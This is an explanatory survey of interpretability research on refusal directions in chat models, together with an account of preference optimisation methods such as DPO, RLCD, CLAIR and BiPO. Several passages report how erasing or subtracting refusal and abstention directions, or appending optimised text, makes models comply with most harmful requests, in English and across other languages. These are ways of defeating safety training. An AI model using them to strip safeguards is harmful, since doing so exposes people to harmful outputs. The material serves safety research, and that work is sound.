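To test whether matching improves a direction, Itai and colleagues also built a second set of directions from unrelated collections, much as Arditi and colleagues had done. For all three reasons, directions from matched pairs changed the model's behaviour more than the second set did, even when each was built from only 64 pairs. The test requests came from the same matching process, which could have favoured the matched directions. Even so, the result goes against the worry that matching removes the signal along with the noise, which one study of topic-matched prompts had seemed to show.

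Despite the weak overlap, steering with the direction for one refusal reason affected refusals for another. Subtracting the safety direction made Qwen give the name of a made-up actress for a film character it had previously responded that it could not recall. Subtracting the ambiguity direction made the model less likely to respond that it lacked knowledge, but hardly changed its safety refusals.

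### Suppressing abstention also weakens safety refusals

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, looked for such side effects on safety. They computed an abstention direction from only harmless material, using three collections of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions lacked evidence, posed unsolvable mathematics problems or rested on false premises. Lim, Kim and colleagues computed one direction from each collection, then used singular value decomposition to find the line that the three most nearly shared. For comparison, they computed a safety-refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts in the usual way.

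The two directions produced different kinds of refusal. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (the answer is Cleopatra). The model replied that there was no record of any such person when the abstention direction was added, and that it couldn't provide information on that when the safety direction was added. Over 100 trivia questions per model, 87% to 96% of valid replies under the abstention direction cited reasons such as missing information or a false premise, while 96% to 100% of those under the safety direction used the language of safety refusals.

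Subtracting the abstention direction nevertheless made all three models answer most of the harmful requests they would normally refuse. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model did not refuse, leaving out garbled replies.

| Harmful requests not refused | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | 1% | 4% |
| Random direction | 7% | 1% | 9% |
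| Abstention direction subtracted | 88% | 72% | 100% |
| Same, after removing its overlap with the safety direction | 87% | 40% | 42% |

Some replies that didn't refuse were harmless. In Qwen, 36% of all replies were harmful, compared with 84% in Llama and 94% in Gemma. Qwen's share was lower because it often reinterpreted the request as something innocent. Even in Qwen, a direction computed without any harmful requests undid much of the model's safety training. A developer who steers a model to say "I don't know" less often could therefore unintentionally weaken its safety refusals.

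The additive picture can explain the last row of the table without assuming that abstention affects safety through anything other than a shared refusal component. Let the three coordinates stand for uncertainty, harm and refusal, so that the abstention direction is (1, 0, 1) and the safety direction is (0, 1, 1). Removing the overlap means subtracting half of the safety direction from the abstention direction, which leaves (1, −0.5, 0.5). Half of the refusal component remains because the safety direction is itself a mixture of harm and refusal. The additive picture would therefore predict a weaker but still substantial effect, as in Qwen and Gemma.

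Llama's result is harder to explain. Its two directions overlapped less, with a cosine similarity of 0.25, so removing the overlap should have changed less. But the size of the overlap does not generally predict the size of the change. Lim and colleagues found similar cosine similarities in Gemma 2 (0.30) and Tulu 3 (0.32), a chat model built on the same base model as Llama 3.1. Yet removing the overlap lowered the non-refusal rate on harmful requests by 46 percentage points in Gemma 2 and by only 12 in Tulu 3.

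The abstention direction may also cover more than abstaining from unanswerable questions. When the researchers added it to casual conversation openers, the three models declined to engage with 64% to 90% of them, compared with 8% to 14% without it. Asked "Hey man, what's up?", Llama replied that there was no earlier conversation or context. Greetings can be answered, so the direction seems to include a general tendency to withhold a reply, which safety refusals may also depend on.

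## How many directions refusal has

The phrase "a single refusal direction" can mean that changing one direction is enough to control refusal, that no other direction has this effect, or that all of a model's refusals depend on the same direction. The original experiment on 13 chat models supports only the claim that one direction is enough, and only for refusals of harmful requests. Later studies have searched for other directions that control refusal and compared directions across kinds of refusal and languages.

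### Enough, but not unique

Suppose a model's later layers produce a refusal whenever two coordinates of an activation sum to more than 4. Harmless requests have the activation (1, 1) and harmful ones have (3, 3). Adding (3, 0) to a harmless request gives (4, 1), and the model refuses because the sum is 5. Erasing the first coordinate of a harmful request gives (0, 3), and the model answers because the sum is 3. The first coordinate therefore passes both tests for a refusal direction. The second coordinate, which is at right angles to the first, also passes both tests, as does the difference of means, (2, 2).

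This model has many refusal directions but only one rule for refusing. One direction can also be enough to control refusal even when two separate mechanisms produce it. Suppose the model instead refuses whenever either coordinate is above 2. Erasing the first coordinate of a harmful request leaves (0, 3), and the model still refuses. Erasing the difference of means leaves (0, 0), and the model answers.

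### Finding directions by optimisation

Averaging gives one vector for each layer and token, so it can't show whether other directions would work as well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such directions. They started with a random direction and scored it on three goals: adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests, erasing it should make the model answer harmful ones, and erasing it should leave the replies to harmless requests unchanged. They then used gradients, as in ordinary training, to improve the score in small steps, but they changed only the direction and kept the model's parameters fixed.

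Averaging has no equivalent of the third goal, which seems to be part of why erasing the averaged direction lowers scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 normally, 52.8 with the averaged direction erased and 56.7 with the optimised one erased. Across seven models, the drop in score was about 40% smaller on average with the optimised direction. The averaged direction apparently contains some information that isn't needed to control refusal.

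Wollschläger and colleagues next looked for regions of working directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every mixture of a few basis directions that uses no negative amounts. In the sum example, (3, 1) and (1, 2) belong to the cone of the two coordinates, and adding either raises the sum. The mixture (1, −1) lies outside the cone, and adding it leaves the sum unchanged. Even a two-dimensional cone contains infinitely many directions.

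The researchers optimised sets of perpendicular basis directions, scoring both the directions themselves and random mixtures of them. They then tested 256 random mixtures from each resulting cone. They found refusal cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

The maximum number of dimensions depends on the model and on how weak a direction can be and still count, so a five-dimensional cone doesn't mean that refusal has five directions. The weakest mixtures of directions became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and in Gemma 2 2B the results were considerably worse beyond four dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones, possibly because their activations are longer (5,120 numbers in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model) and leave more room for directions at right angles.

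### Right angles and independence

If two directions are at right angles, erasing one doesn't change an activation's projection onto the other. This holds only at the layer where the erasure happens. Suppose the next layer adds half of the first coordinate to the second. The activation (3, 3) then becomes (3, 4.5), but if the first coordinate is erased beforehand, it becomes (0, 3). The erasure has indirectly lowered the second coordinate from 4.5 to 3.

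Wollschläger and colleagues found this effect in real models. They optimised a refusal direction at right angles to the difference of means. Erasing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if erasing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer under study. When they added this goal to the search, they still found several refusal directions independent of the difference of means and of one another. Each new direction tended to have a weaker effect than the last, but all were clearly more effective than random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing several of them together suppressed refusal more than erasing one.

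The researchers conclude from this that several distinct mechanisms produce refusal, but the evidence is also consistent with a single mechanism. In the model that refuses when the sum is above 4, erasing the first coordinate leaves the second unchanged, and erasing both lowers the sum further than erasing one, yet a single rule turns both coordinates into a refusal. The experiments show that refusal has several separable inputs, but not whether those inputs pass through a common final step.

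It is also unclear whether models ordinarily use these directions, since optimisation can find any direction that works. Wollschläger and colleagues moved the activations away from one of them by appending specially constructed text to harmful requests, and the model answered 36% of the requests. This shows that text alone can change the activation along that direction, but it doesn't show that the model uses the direction much when handling ordinary requests. The researchers also point out that they optimised all their directions towards the same target replies, which may have hidden mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal.

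### Eleven categories of refusal

Joad and colleagues looked for such differences by computing a separate direction for each of eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance. Six categories involved safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four contained requests the model can't properly answer, such as incomplete requests or ones that treat it as a human. The last was over-refusal. They used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

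The directions differed considerably between categories. In Gemma, the cosine similarity was 0.92 between the directions for crime and hate speech, 0.40 between crime and incomplete requests, and −0.06 between over-refusal and incomplete requests. Sampling error can't explain these differences, because directions computed from different samples of the same category typically had a similarity of at least 0.95. The safety and policy directions formed one cluster, and the directions for requests the model can't answer formed another.

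The researchers then steered each model along each direction and counted how many of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests it refused. The table shows four of the directions in Gemma. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests refused, then the share of harmless ones.

| Direction computed from | 30% of full strength | 60% | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 98%, 66% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
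| Unqualified advice | 98%, 82% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Treating the model as human | 95%, 38% | 100%, 66% | 100%, 97% |
| Incomplete requests | 92%, 38% | 94%, 47% | 98%, 88% |

The directions look alike at full strength because the model refuses almost everything. They look different at lower strengths, but much of the difference is in scale. The direction for treating the model as human gives nearly the same two rates at 60% strength as the direction for crime does at 30%. This supports the researchers' description of a shared control knob, with some directions needing more strength than others to produce the same effect.

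The evidence for a shared trade-off is weaker than it looks, though. Even with steering at a tenth of full strength, the model refused about 90% or more of the harmful requests, which left little room for one direction to appear more selective than another. The low refusal rates for harmless requests are also puzzling, because the researchers chose the test requests so that the unsteered model would refuse half of each group.

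Erasing the directions gave much less uniform results. In Gemma, no direction computed from a single category stopped more than about 14% of refusals across the mixture of categories, and most stopped under 5%. Directions computed from a mixture of all eleven categories did better on average. The results also depended heavily on which few dozen requests were averaged. In Qwen, five samples from the same mixture gave directions that stopped between 17% and 64% of refusals. So a direction that reliably causes refusals when added may do little to prevent them when erased, as in the model with two triggers.

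### Differences in the style of refusal

The choice of direction had a clearer effect on how the models refused. Joad and colleagues asked a steered model how to steal money from an old lady. With the direction for treating the model as human, it replied that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. With the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it didn't understand the question and needed more context. With the direction for unqualified advice, it said that theft was illegal and that it was not a lawyer.

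A language model classified the reasons given in 25 steered replies per direction. In Gemma, all the replies under the human-treatment direction cited the model's limitations, and 88% of those under the crime direction cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where the human-treatment direction most often produced safety refusals.

These styles could simply reflect the topics of the requests behind each direction. To test this, the researchers rewrote safety requests to keep their topics but invite a refusal based on the model's abilities. Steering Gemma with the direction from the rewritten requests raised the number of such refusals from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the six kinds of rewriting had no such effect, so this method only partly separates topic from style.

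Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, changed the style of refusals while keeping the decision to refuse nearly constant. They gave Gemma 2 9B ten requests about itself that it already declined or deflected, such as requests to reveal its system prompt. Adding a direction computed from harmful requests left more than 80% of these refusals in place, but words and phrases about harm rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same length gave at most 2.2. The reverse experiment, adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests, had a much smaller effect, raising phrases such as "language model" from 0.2 to 2.8 per 100 tokens.

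Joad and colleagues suggest that the directions have similar effects because they share many components. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. For each category, they listed the 1,000 entries whose activity rose most from answered harmless requests to refused requests. At one middle layer, 893 entries appeared in all eleven lists. Some of this overlap may arise because ten of the categories used the same pool of harmless requests.

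Over-refusal fits the idea of a common core less well. The same researchers compared harmless requests that a model had wrongly refused with harmless ones it had answered. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the direction for refused harmful requests. If both contained a large shared refusal component, the similarity should have been much higher. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also found that it took more dimensions to account for 80% of the variation in activations for over-refusals than for refusals of harmful requests. However, much of that variation may have nothing to do with controlling refusal.

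### Transfer between languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a refusal direction computed in English works in other languages. They translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages, then erased the English direction while models processed the harmful requests in each language. Compliance rose substantially in all of them, including languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Arabic, Thai and Korean.

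Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests also transferred, raising compliance to around 90% or more in the other languages in which the models had reliably refused. Yoruba was the exception among the 14 languages, because the three main models already complied with 57% to 83% of harmful requests in it. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

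Models refuse less often in some languages, even if the same direction controls refusal in all of them. Wang and colleagues found that the directions were roughly parallel across languages, but that harmful and harmless requests were less clearly separated outside English. For example, projections onto the direction might average 6 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones in English, but 3 and 1 in another language, because harmful requests in that language don't move the activations as far along the direction.

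Yoruba was the only language in that study that was clearly low-resource, meaning it has little text and few tools for training models. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests in each language, first normally and then with a direction from one of four languages erased.

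| Language of requests | No change | English direction | Belarusian direction | Bashkir direction | Tajik direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | 100% | 93% | 6% | 33% |
| Belarusian | 25% | 100% | 96% | 44% | 72% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 98% | 90% | 72% | 89% |
| Tajik | 92% | 99% | 97% | 85% | 92% |

The high starting rates in Bashkir and Tajik make the raw figures misleading, because compliance can't rise far above 92%. Ivanova therefore divides each increase by the largest increase possible. Erasing the English direction raised compliance in Tajik from 92.0% to 99.1%, which is 7.1 of the 8.0 available points, or 89%. Erasing the Belarusian direction produced only 13% of the possible increase in Bashkir, and erasing the Tajik direction had no effect in Tajik.

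Ivanova concludes that directions from languages with very weak safety behaviour fail to control refusal reliably in any language. This is broadly right for Bashkir, but the Tajik direction raised compliance from 5% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian. The Tajik direction seems to contain some of what controls refusal, along with much else. That would make sense if the model rarely refuses in Tajik, because harmful and harmless requests would then differ little in refusal. The results come from one model, and Ivanova used knowledge of related languages to check the machine translations, with the least confidence for Bashkir.

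Transfer between languages is asymmetric. The English direction had a large effect in Bashkir and Tajik, and adding it also cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the English signal appears in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For each language, the researchers took the average difference between harmful and harmless requests and projected it onto the English refusal direction. In most combinations of language and model, the projection was less than 10% of its English value, and in several it was negative. The main exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. Rewriting the translated requests to suit local usage made little difference to the overall pattern.

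Oppong and colleagues didn't steer the models, so these measurements don't show that the English direction would fail to control refusal in those languages. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that steering with English activations restored refusals in Hausa, Igbo, Igala and Yoruba, although the transfer failed where the models' refusal rates without steering were very low or very high. A model can therefore respond to the English direction even in a language where harmful requests hardly activate that direction.

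### Which claims hold up

One direction is enough to control refusals of harmful requests in most of the models tested, but not all. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that erasing one direction ended refusal in two model families but only halved it in a third. In *Skin-Deep* (2026), at least one of the directions tested detectably reduced refusals in four of six models. The difference of means worked for Qwen and SOLAR, while the first principal component gave the clearest result for Llama.

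More than one direction controls refusal, as the cones and the independent directions show. Not all refusals depend on the same direction, since erasing a safety direction leaves many other refusals in place. However, many kinds of refusal share a component that is strong enough to trigger a refusal when researchers add it. A stronger version of this claim holds between languages, but only for directions computed in languages where the model refuses reliably.

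Refusal may be concentrated in so few directions because of how refusals begin. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traced the refusal direction of a small OLMo 2 model to the training signal from the first token of each refusal. If nearly all the refusals in the training data open with the same words, each example pushes the activations in roughly the same direction. In controlled fine-tuning, refusals with more varied openings could spread these changes over more dimensions. The number of directions would then depend partly on how developers write their training examples, and could differ between two models that refuse the same requests.

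## Preference optimisation: training on the same kind of pairs

Preference optimisation uses the same kind of pairs as steering, but it changes the model's parameters, so its effects persist. Developers used it to train several of the chat models in which researchers later found refusal directions, including Gemma and Llama 2. How this training works therefore affects what those directions can represent.

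### The objective of direct preference optimisation

To train a language model on preferences, developers originally trained a separate reward model to score answers, then used reinforcement learning to move the language model towards answers with high scores. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

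DPO needs two copies of the model. Training changes one copy, written π. The other, the reference model π_ref, is a frozen copy from before training. For a request *x* and an answer *y*, the log-ratio

*ρ*(*y*) = log π(*y* | *x*) − log π_ref(*y* | *x*)

measures how much more probable the answer has become. It starts at 0, rises if training makes the answer more probable, and falls below 0 if training makes it less probable. With a chosen answer *y_w* and a rejected answer *y_l*, the loss for one pair is

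loss = −log σ(β[*ρ*(*y_w*) − *ρ*(*y_l*)]).

The margin *m* is the difference between the two log-ratios, shown in square brackets, multiplied by the constant β. The logistic function σ(*m*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m*)) turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for choices between two options, this number is the probability that a judge would pick the chosen answer. The negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is small. Training adjusts the parameters of π to lower the average loss over all the pairs.

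The reference model cancels out differences in probability that existed between the answers before training. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so any long text is improbable. A one-line refusal might have a log-probability of −10 and a 200-word explanation −300. If these were compared directly, the refusal would score 290 higher whatever its quality. Instead, each answer is scored by how far its log-probability has moved from the reference model's, so both start at 0. According to *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes a software toolkit for this kind of training, the reference should be the model that wrote the answers. If that model isn't available, developers can approximate it by first fine-tuning on the preferred answers.

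### A worked example

Suppose β is 0.1 and, partway through training, the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected answer has a log-ratio of −3. The chosen answer is now about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected answer is about a twentieth as probable.

| | Start of training | Partway through |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of chosen answer | 0 | +2 |
| Log-ratio of rejected answer | 0 | −3 |
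| Margin | 0 | 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 |
| Probability of the chosen answer winning, σ(*m*) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Gradient weight, 1 − σ(*m*) | 0.5 | 0.38 |

Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. This update is scaled by β times the pair's gradient weight. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has a weight near 0 and hardly affects the parameters. A pair with a margin of −0.5, which the model ranks incorrectly, has a weight of 0.62.

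*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) describes β as controlling how far the trained model diverges from the reference. With β at 0.5, the same log-ratios would give a margin of 2.5, a loss of 0.08 and a weight of 0.08, so the pair would have little influence. With β at 0.1, the gap between the log-ratios has to reach 25 instead of 5 before the weight falls to 0.08. β also multiplies the gradient, so a higher β makes the gradient larger at the start of training but also makes it shrink sooner.

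The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 also give a margin of 0.5, although both answers have then become less probable and the lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that DPO can raise the probability of both answers, lower both, or raise one and lower the other, and that these cases may produce very different models.

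A preference also doesn't show whether the chosen answer is better than what the model already writes. Suppose the chosen answers would score 8 out of 10, the rejected ones 6, and the model's own answers 9. Making the chosen answers more probable would then make the model worse. The researchers' alternative, anchored preference optimisation, lets developers specify whether each probability should rise or fall. One version raises the probability of the chosen answers and lowers that of the rejected ones. Another, meant for a model that is already better than its training data, lowers both probabilities, but lowers that of the rejected answers more.

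### Pairs from opposite prompts

DPO raises the probability of every feature that distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one, including features unrelated to why someone preferred it. The two requirements for a good contrastive pair therefore apply to preference pairs too, and several researchers have tried to build pairs that meet them.

The usual way to make preference pairs without human judges was to sample two answers to the same prompt and have a language model pick the better one. This produced many pairs whose answers hardly differed. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user wants help to smear someone. Both sampled answers went along with the request, yet the judging model gave one a 58% probability of being better. Choosing between two bad answers adds mostly noise to the training data.

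Their method, reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, generates the two answers from prompts that differ only in a short description of the assistant, such as "harmless" in one and "harmful" in the other. The answer to the "harmless" prompt automatically counts as the preferred one, so no judge is needed. In the smear example, one reply called the plan a bad idea and the other encouraged it. The researchers wanted the prompts to differ as much as possible in the attribute and as little as possible in wording, and advised developers to concentrate on keeping the wording similar.

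The RLCD experiments used more than 40,000 conversations each for harmlessness and helpfulness, and 40,000 premises for story outlines. The researchers trained a preference model on the resulting pairs, then used reinforcement learning, not DPO, to train LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model. They also tried generating the pairs with the larger LLaMA-30B. Human raters compared the finished model with one trained on judged pairs and with one fine-tuned only on the answers to the positive prompts. The table gives RLCD's ratings; the two ratings in each comparison add up to 9, so 4.5 is a tie.

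| RLCD compared with | Task | Pairs from 7B model | Pairs from 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged pairs | Harmlessness | 5.62 | 4.71 |
| Judged pairs | Helpfulness | 5.88 | 4.51 |
| Judged pairs | Story outlines | 5.97 | 4.76 |
| Positive answers only | Harmlessness | 4.51 | 4.80 |
| Positive answers only | Helpfulness | 5.73 | 5.72 |
| Positive answers only | Story outlines | 5.67 | 5.78 |

RLCD's advantage over judged pairs was large with the 7B model and nearly disappeared with the 30B model, presumably because a stronger model is a better judge of similar answers. The case for clearer contrasts is therefore strongest when the judge is weak, and today's judges are far stronger than either model. For harmlessness, training on the 7B model's pairs was no better than fine-tuning on the positive answers alone, so the harmful answers added little.

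### Pairs from small revisions

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues instead made the answers in each pair more alike. In their method, contrastive learning from AI revisions (CLAIR), the model to be trained writes the losing answer, and a stronger model revises it as little as possible to produce the winning one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the original answers, and GPT-4 Turbo revised them to be clearer, more correct and more engaging. In one example, Llama counted two Parisian restaurants in a table of five, and the revision corrected this to three.

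The CLAIR paper compares its method with three other ways of making pairs for the same 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The similarity score below is the number of tokens the two answers share, as a percentage of all the tokens in either. The edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one answer into the other.

| How the pair was made | Similarity | Edit distance |
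|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo revises Llama's answer (CLAIR) | 43 | 1,108 |
| Judge picks between two answers from Llama | 39 | 1,258 |
| GPT-4 Turbo writes the winner from scratch | 24 | 1,607 |
| Judge picks between answers from other models | 18 | 1,203 |

CLAIR's pairs produced the best model. Together with anchored preference optimisation, they raised Llama's score by 7.65% on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark whose rankings correlate well with human judgements. This closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers attribute most of the gain to the closer contrast between the answers in each pair. As a control, they used pairs in which the stronger model also supplied the better answer, but wrote it from scratch rather than staying close to the original. They also found that training on high-quality answers could make a model worse when the answers in a pair differed in many uncontrolled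 ways.

By these measures, though, CLAIR's pairs were only slightly more alike than two answers from the same model. An instruction to improve engagement can also change the style of the answers in a consistent way. In the restaurant example, the revision corrected the count but also added a line about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital". If most of the revisions add phrases like this, a model trained on the pairs learns to write them.

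### Why one pair of tokens gives one direction

Training on preferences and steering with a vector can have similar effects on a model's final activation, and the simplest case is a choice between two next tokens, such as "Sorry" and "Sure". A language model has an output vector *u_t* for every token *t* in its vocabulary. The token's score is *h* · *u_t*, where *h* is the final activation and the dot stands for the same calculation as in a projection. The model converts the scores into probabilities:

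*P*(*t*) = exp(*h* · *u_t*) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the sum of exp(*h* · *u_t*) over the whole vocabulary. Taking logarithms gives log *P*(*t*) = *h* · *u_t* − log *Z*. Because *Z* is the same for both tokens, it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from the other:

log *P*(Sorry) − log *P*(Sure) = *h* · (*u*_Sorry − *u*_Sure) = *h* · *v*.

The gap is therefore linear in the activation, and moving the activation along *v* widens it fastest. For example, let the activation *h* be (2, 1), *u*_Sorry (1, 0) and *u*_Sure (0, 1). Then *v* is (1, −1) and the gap is 1, so "Sorry" is about 2.7 times as probable as "Sure". Adding half of *v* moves the activation to (2.5, 0.5) and raises the gap to 2, which makes "Sorry" about 7.4 times as probable. If a pair consists of these two tokens, DPO pushes the activation in the same direction as a steering vector along *v* would.

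Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) note in *MetaSteer* that *v* depends on the two tokens, which change from pair to pair. DPO therefore does not necessarily push all activations in one common direction. For example, developers might prefer "Sorry" to "Sure" for a request to buy cocaine, and the reverse for a request to buy a can of coke. The two vectors are exact opposites, so no single vector added to every activation could widen both gaps. A model trained on both pairs has to shift its activations differently for the two requests.

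The formula also covers only one token at a time. For longer answers, it is exact only at the first token where the two texts differ, because after that the model is processing different texts and its activations differ. In the restaurant example, the original continues with "we can use" where the revision has "let's consider". The formula gives a direction there for "let" over "we", which has nothing to do with counting restaurants.

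Refusal may be a special case. If thousands of preferred answers open with "I'm sorry" and the rejected ones with "Sure", the vectors for these pairs are nearly the same, which fits Labunets's finding about the first token of each refusal.

### Evidence for a shared shift

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue that DPO works in practice like a single steering vector. They trained the base version of Llama 2 7B with DPO on two general preference datasets about helpful and harmless answers, keeping its token vectors fixed. They then ran new prompts through the original and trained models, subtracted the original model's final-layer activation from the trained model's, and averaged the differences over all the prompts.

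The individual shifts pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities to the average shift mostly between 0.92 and 0.96. When the researchers broke the whole set of shifts down into perpendicular directions, the second-largest component was typically less than a tenth the size of the largest. The concentration in one direction was clearest in layers 22 to 30 of the model's 32.

Adding the shift to the untrained model improved its alignment and toxicity scores up to a point, but larger shifts made the text drift from what the prompt asked for. Subtracting the average shift from the trained model made it behave almost like the untrained one. This second result is largely expected, because training shifted every activation in nearly the same way, so subtracting the average should roughly restore the old activations.

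These results show that most of the change in the final activations was common to all prompts, but they don't show that the common part encodes the preferences. A base model continues text and doesn't reliably answer as an assistant, so almost any training on conversations might shift its activations in a common direction. Fine-tuning the same base model on the preferred answers alone would show how much of the shift is specific to DPO. The part that isn't shared may also matter more than its size suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.94 leaves about 12% of a shift's squared length outside the common direction. Any change that distinguishes the request for coke from the request for cocaine must be in that 12%, because the common shift is the same for both.

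Raina and colleagues also treat two different vectors as the same. Their derivation concerns the difference between two tokens' output vectors, while their experiments measure the average shift over many prompts. These would match only if the token differences clustered around one direction, which the derivation assumes without proof. Measurements of activations also can't support their broader conclusion that DPO teaches models to behave in an aligned way without believing in it.

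Other experiments suggest that a single vector captures some preferences much better than others. Jafari and colleagues used a DPO loss to train small additions to the parameters of a model's attention components, so that the effect on activations could vary with the text. For 150 concepts and six models, they compared the average change in activations with an ordinary steering vector for the same concept. The two agreed best for broad changes such as the language or format of a reply, and less well for how a text develops an argument. Where they agreed poorly, a different fixed vector might still work better. But Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) report in *The Anatomy of Alignment* that fixed vectors did not lower the loss on preference data as much as a correction that varied with the activation.

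### Learning a steering vector from preferences

If one vector is enough for a behaviour, researchers can also train that vector directly. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to do this, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*. They developed it because vectors built from answer letters can have little effect on written replies. In one example, a user has found buried gold and asks Llama 2 whether to keep it secret. The researchers filled in the letter for keeping the gold and added the steering vector for wealth-seeking, but the model still went on to recommend honesty.

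BiPO uses complete written answers instead. It adds a vector *v*, which starts at zero, to the activations at one layer and trains only that vector. In Llama 2 7B, this means training 4,096 numbers instead of about 7 billion. The model with *v* added replaces π in the DPO loss, and the same model without *v* is the reference.

At each step, the method randomly chooses a sign *d*, either +1 or −1, and adds *dv* to the activations. The loss is

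−log σ(*d*β[*ρ*(*y_T*) − *ρ*(*y_O*)]),

where *y_T* shows the target behaviour, *y_O* shows the opposite, and each log-ratio compares the steered model with the unsteered one. When *d* is +1, this is the ordinary DPO loss. When *d* is −1, the opposite answer becomes the preferred one, so subtracting the vector has to produce the opposite behaviour.

Suppose that adding *v* gives log-ratios of +2 for the target answer and −3 for its opposite, while subtracting *v* gives −1 and +1. With β at 0.1, the margins are 0.5 for adding and −0.1 × (−1 − 1) = 0.2 for subtracting, and the losses are 0.47 and 0.60. Because subtraction has the higher loss, training adjusts *v* slightly more to improve subtraction. Averaging makes no such adjustment for the less effective operation, which may be part of the reason adding the sycophancy vector to Llama 2 13B did not raise the model's score, although subtracting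 the vector lowered it.

Cao and colleagues report that their vectors effectively steer personas, truthfulness and hallucination in open-ended text. They also found that the vectors could be combined and transferred to other models. But the method adds the same vector to every request, so it can't represent a preference that depends on the request, such as refusing to help buy cocaine while answering a question about coke.

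Later methods relax this restriction or change what the vector consists of. *YaPO* (2026) learns sparse vectors, in which most entries are zero. *DSPA*, by Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, uses preference data to work out which features of a prompt should go with which features of the reply, then adjusts only features that are already active. This improved the scores of two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-8B on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, without changing any parameters.

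### The same pairs for training and for steering

Two studies used the same pairs for DPO and for steering, with very different results. In the first, *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) took 100 pairs of better and worse answers to mathematics questions and 100 pairs of programming answers. They computed a difference of means for each subject, added it to five small models, and tested them on short versions of two standard benchmarks.

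| Share solved | Mathematics, unsteered | Mathematics, steered | Programming, unsteered | Programming, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

They compared this steering method with DPO and with simple preference optimisation (SimPO), a variant that drops the reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by its length. They ran both methods on the same 100 pairs and, in further runs, on 1,000 and 10,000 pairs. On mathematics, steering beat the best of these runs by a relative 2% to 29% in four of the five models and tied with SimPO in the smallest. Building the vector for the 8B model took about 25 seconds, compared with 2,444 seconds for DPO.

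The comparison's setup favours steering in two ways. For each model, La Cava and Tagarelli searched for the best layer, token, strength and even random sample of pairs, and reported the best result. They also gave DPO very little training. Three passes through 100 pairs in batches of 32 is about 10 updates, and one pass through 10,000 pairs in batches of 256 is about 40. For roughly half the updates, the learning rate was still rising to its full value. Steering clearly improved on the untrained models, but the study doesn't show that steering would beat DPO with longer training.

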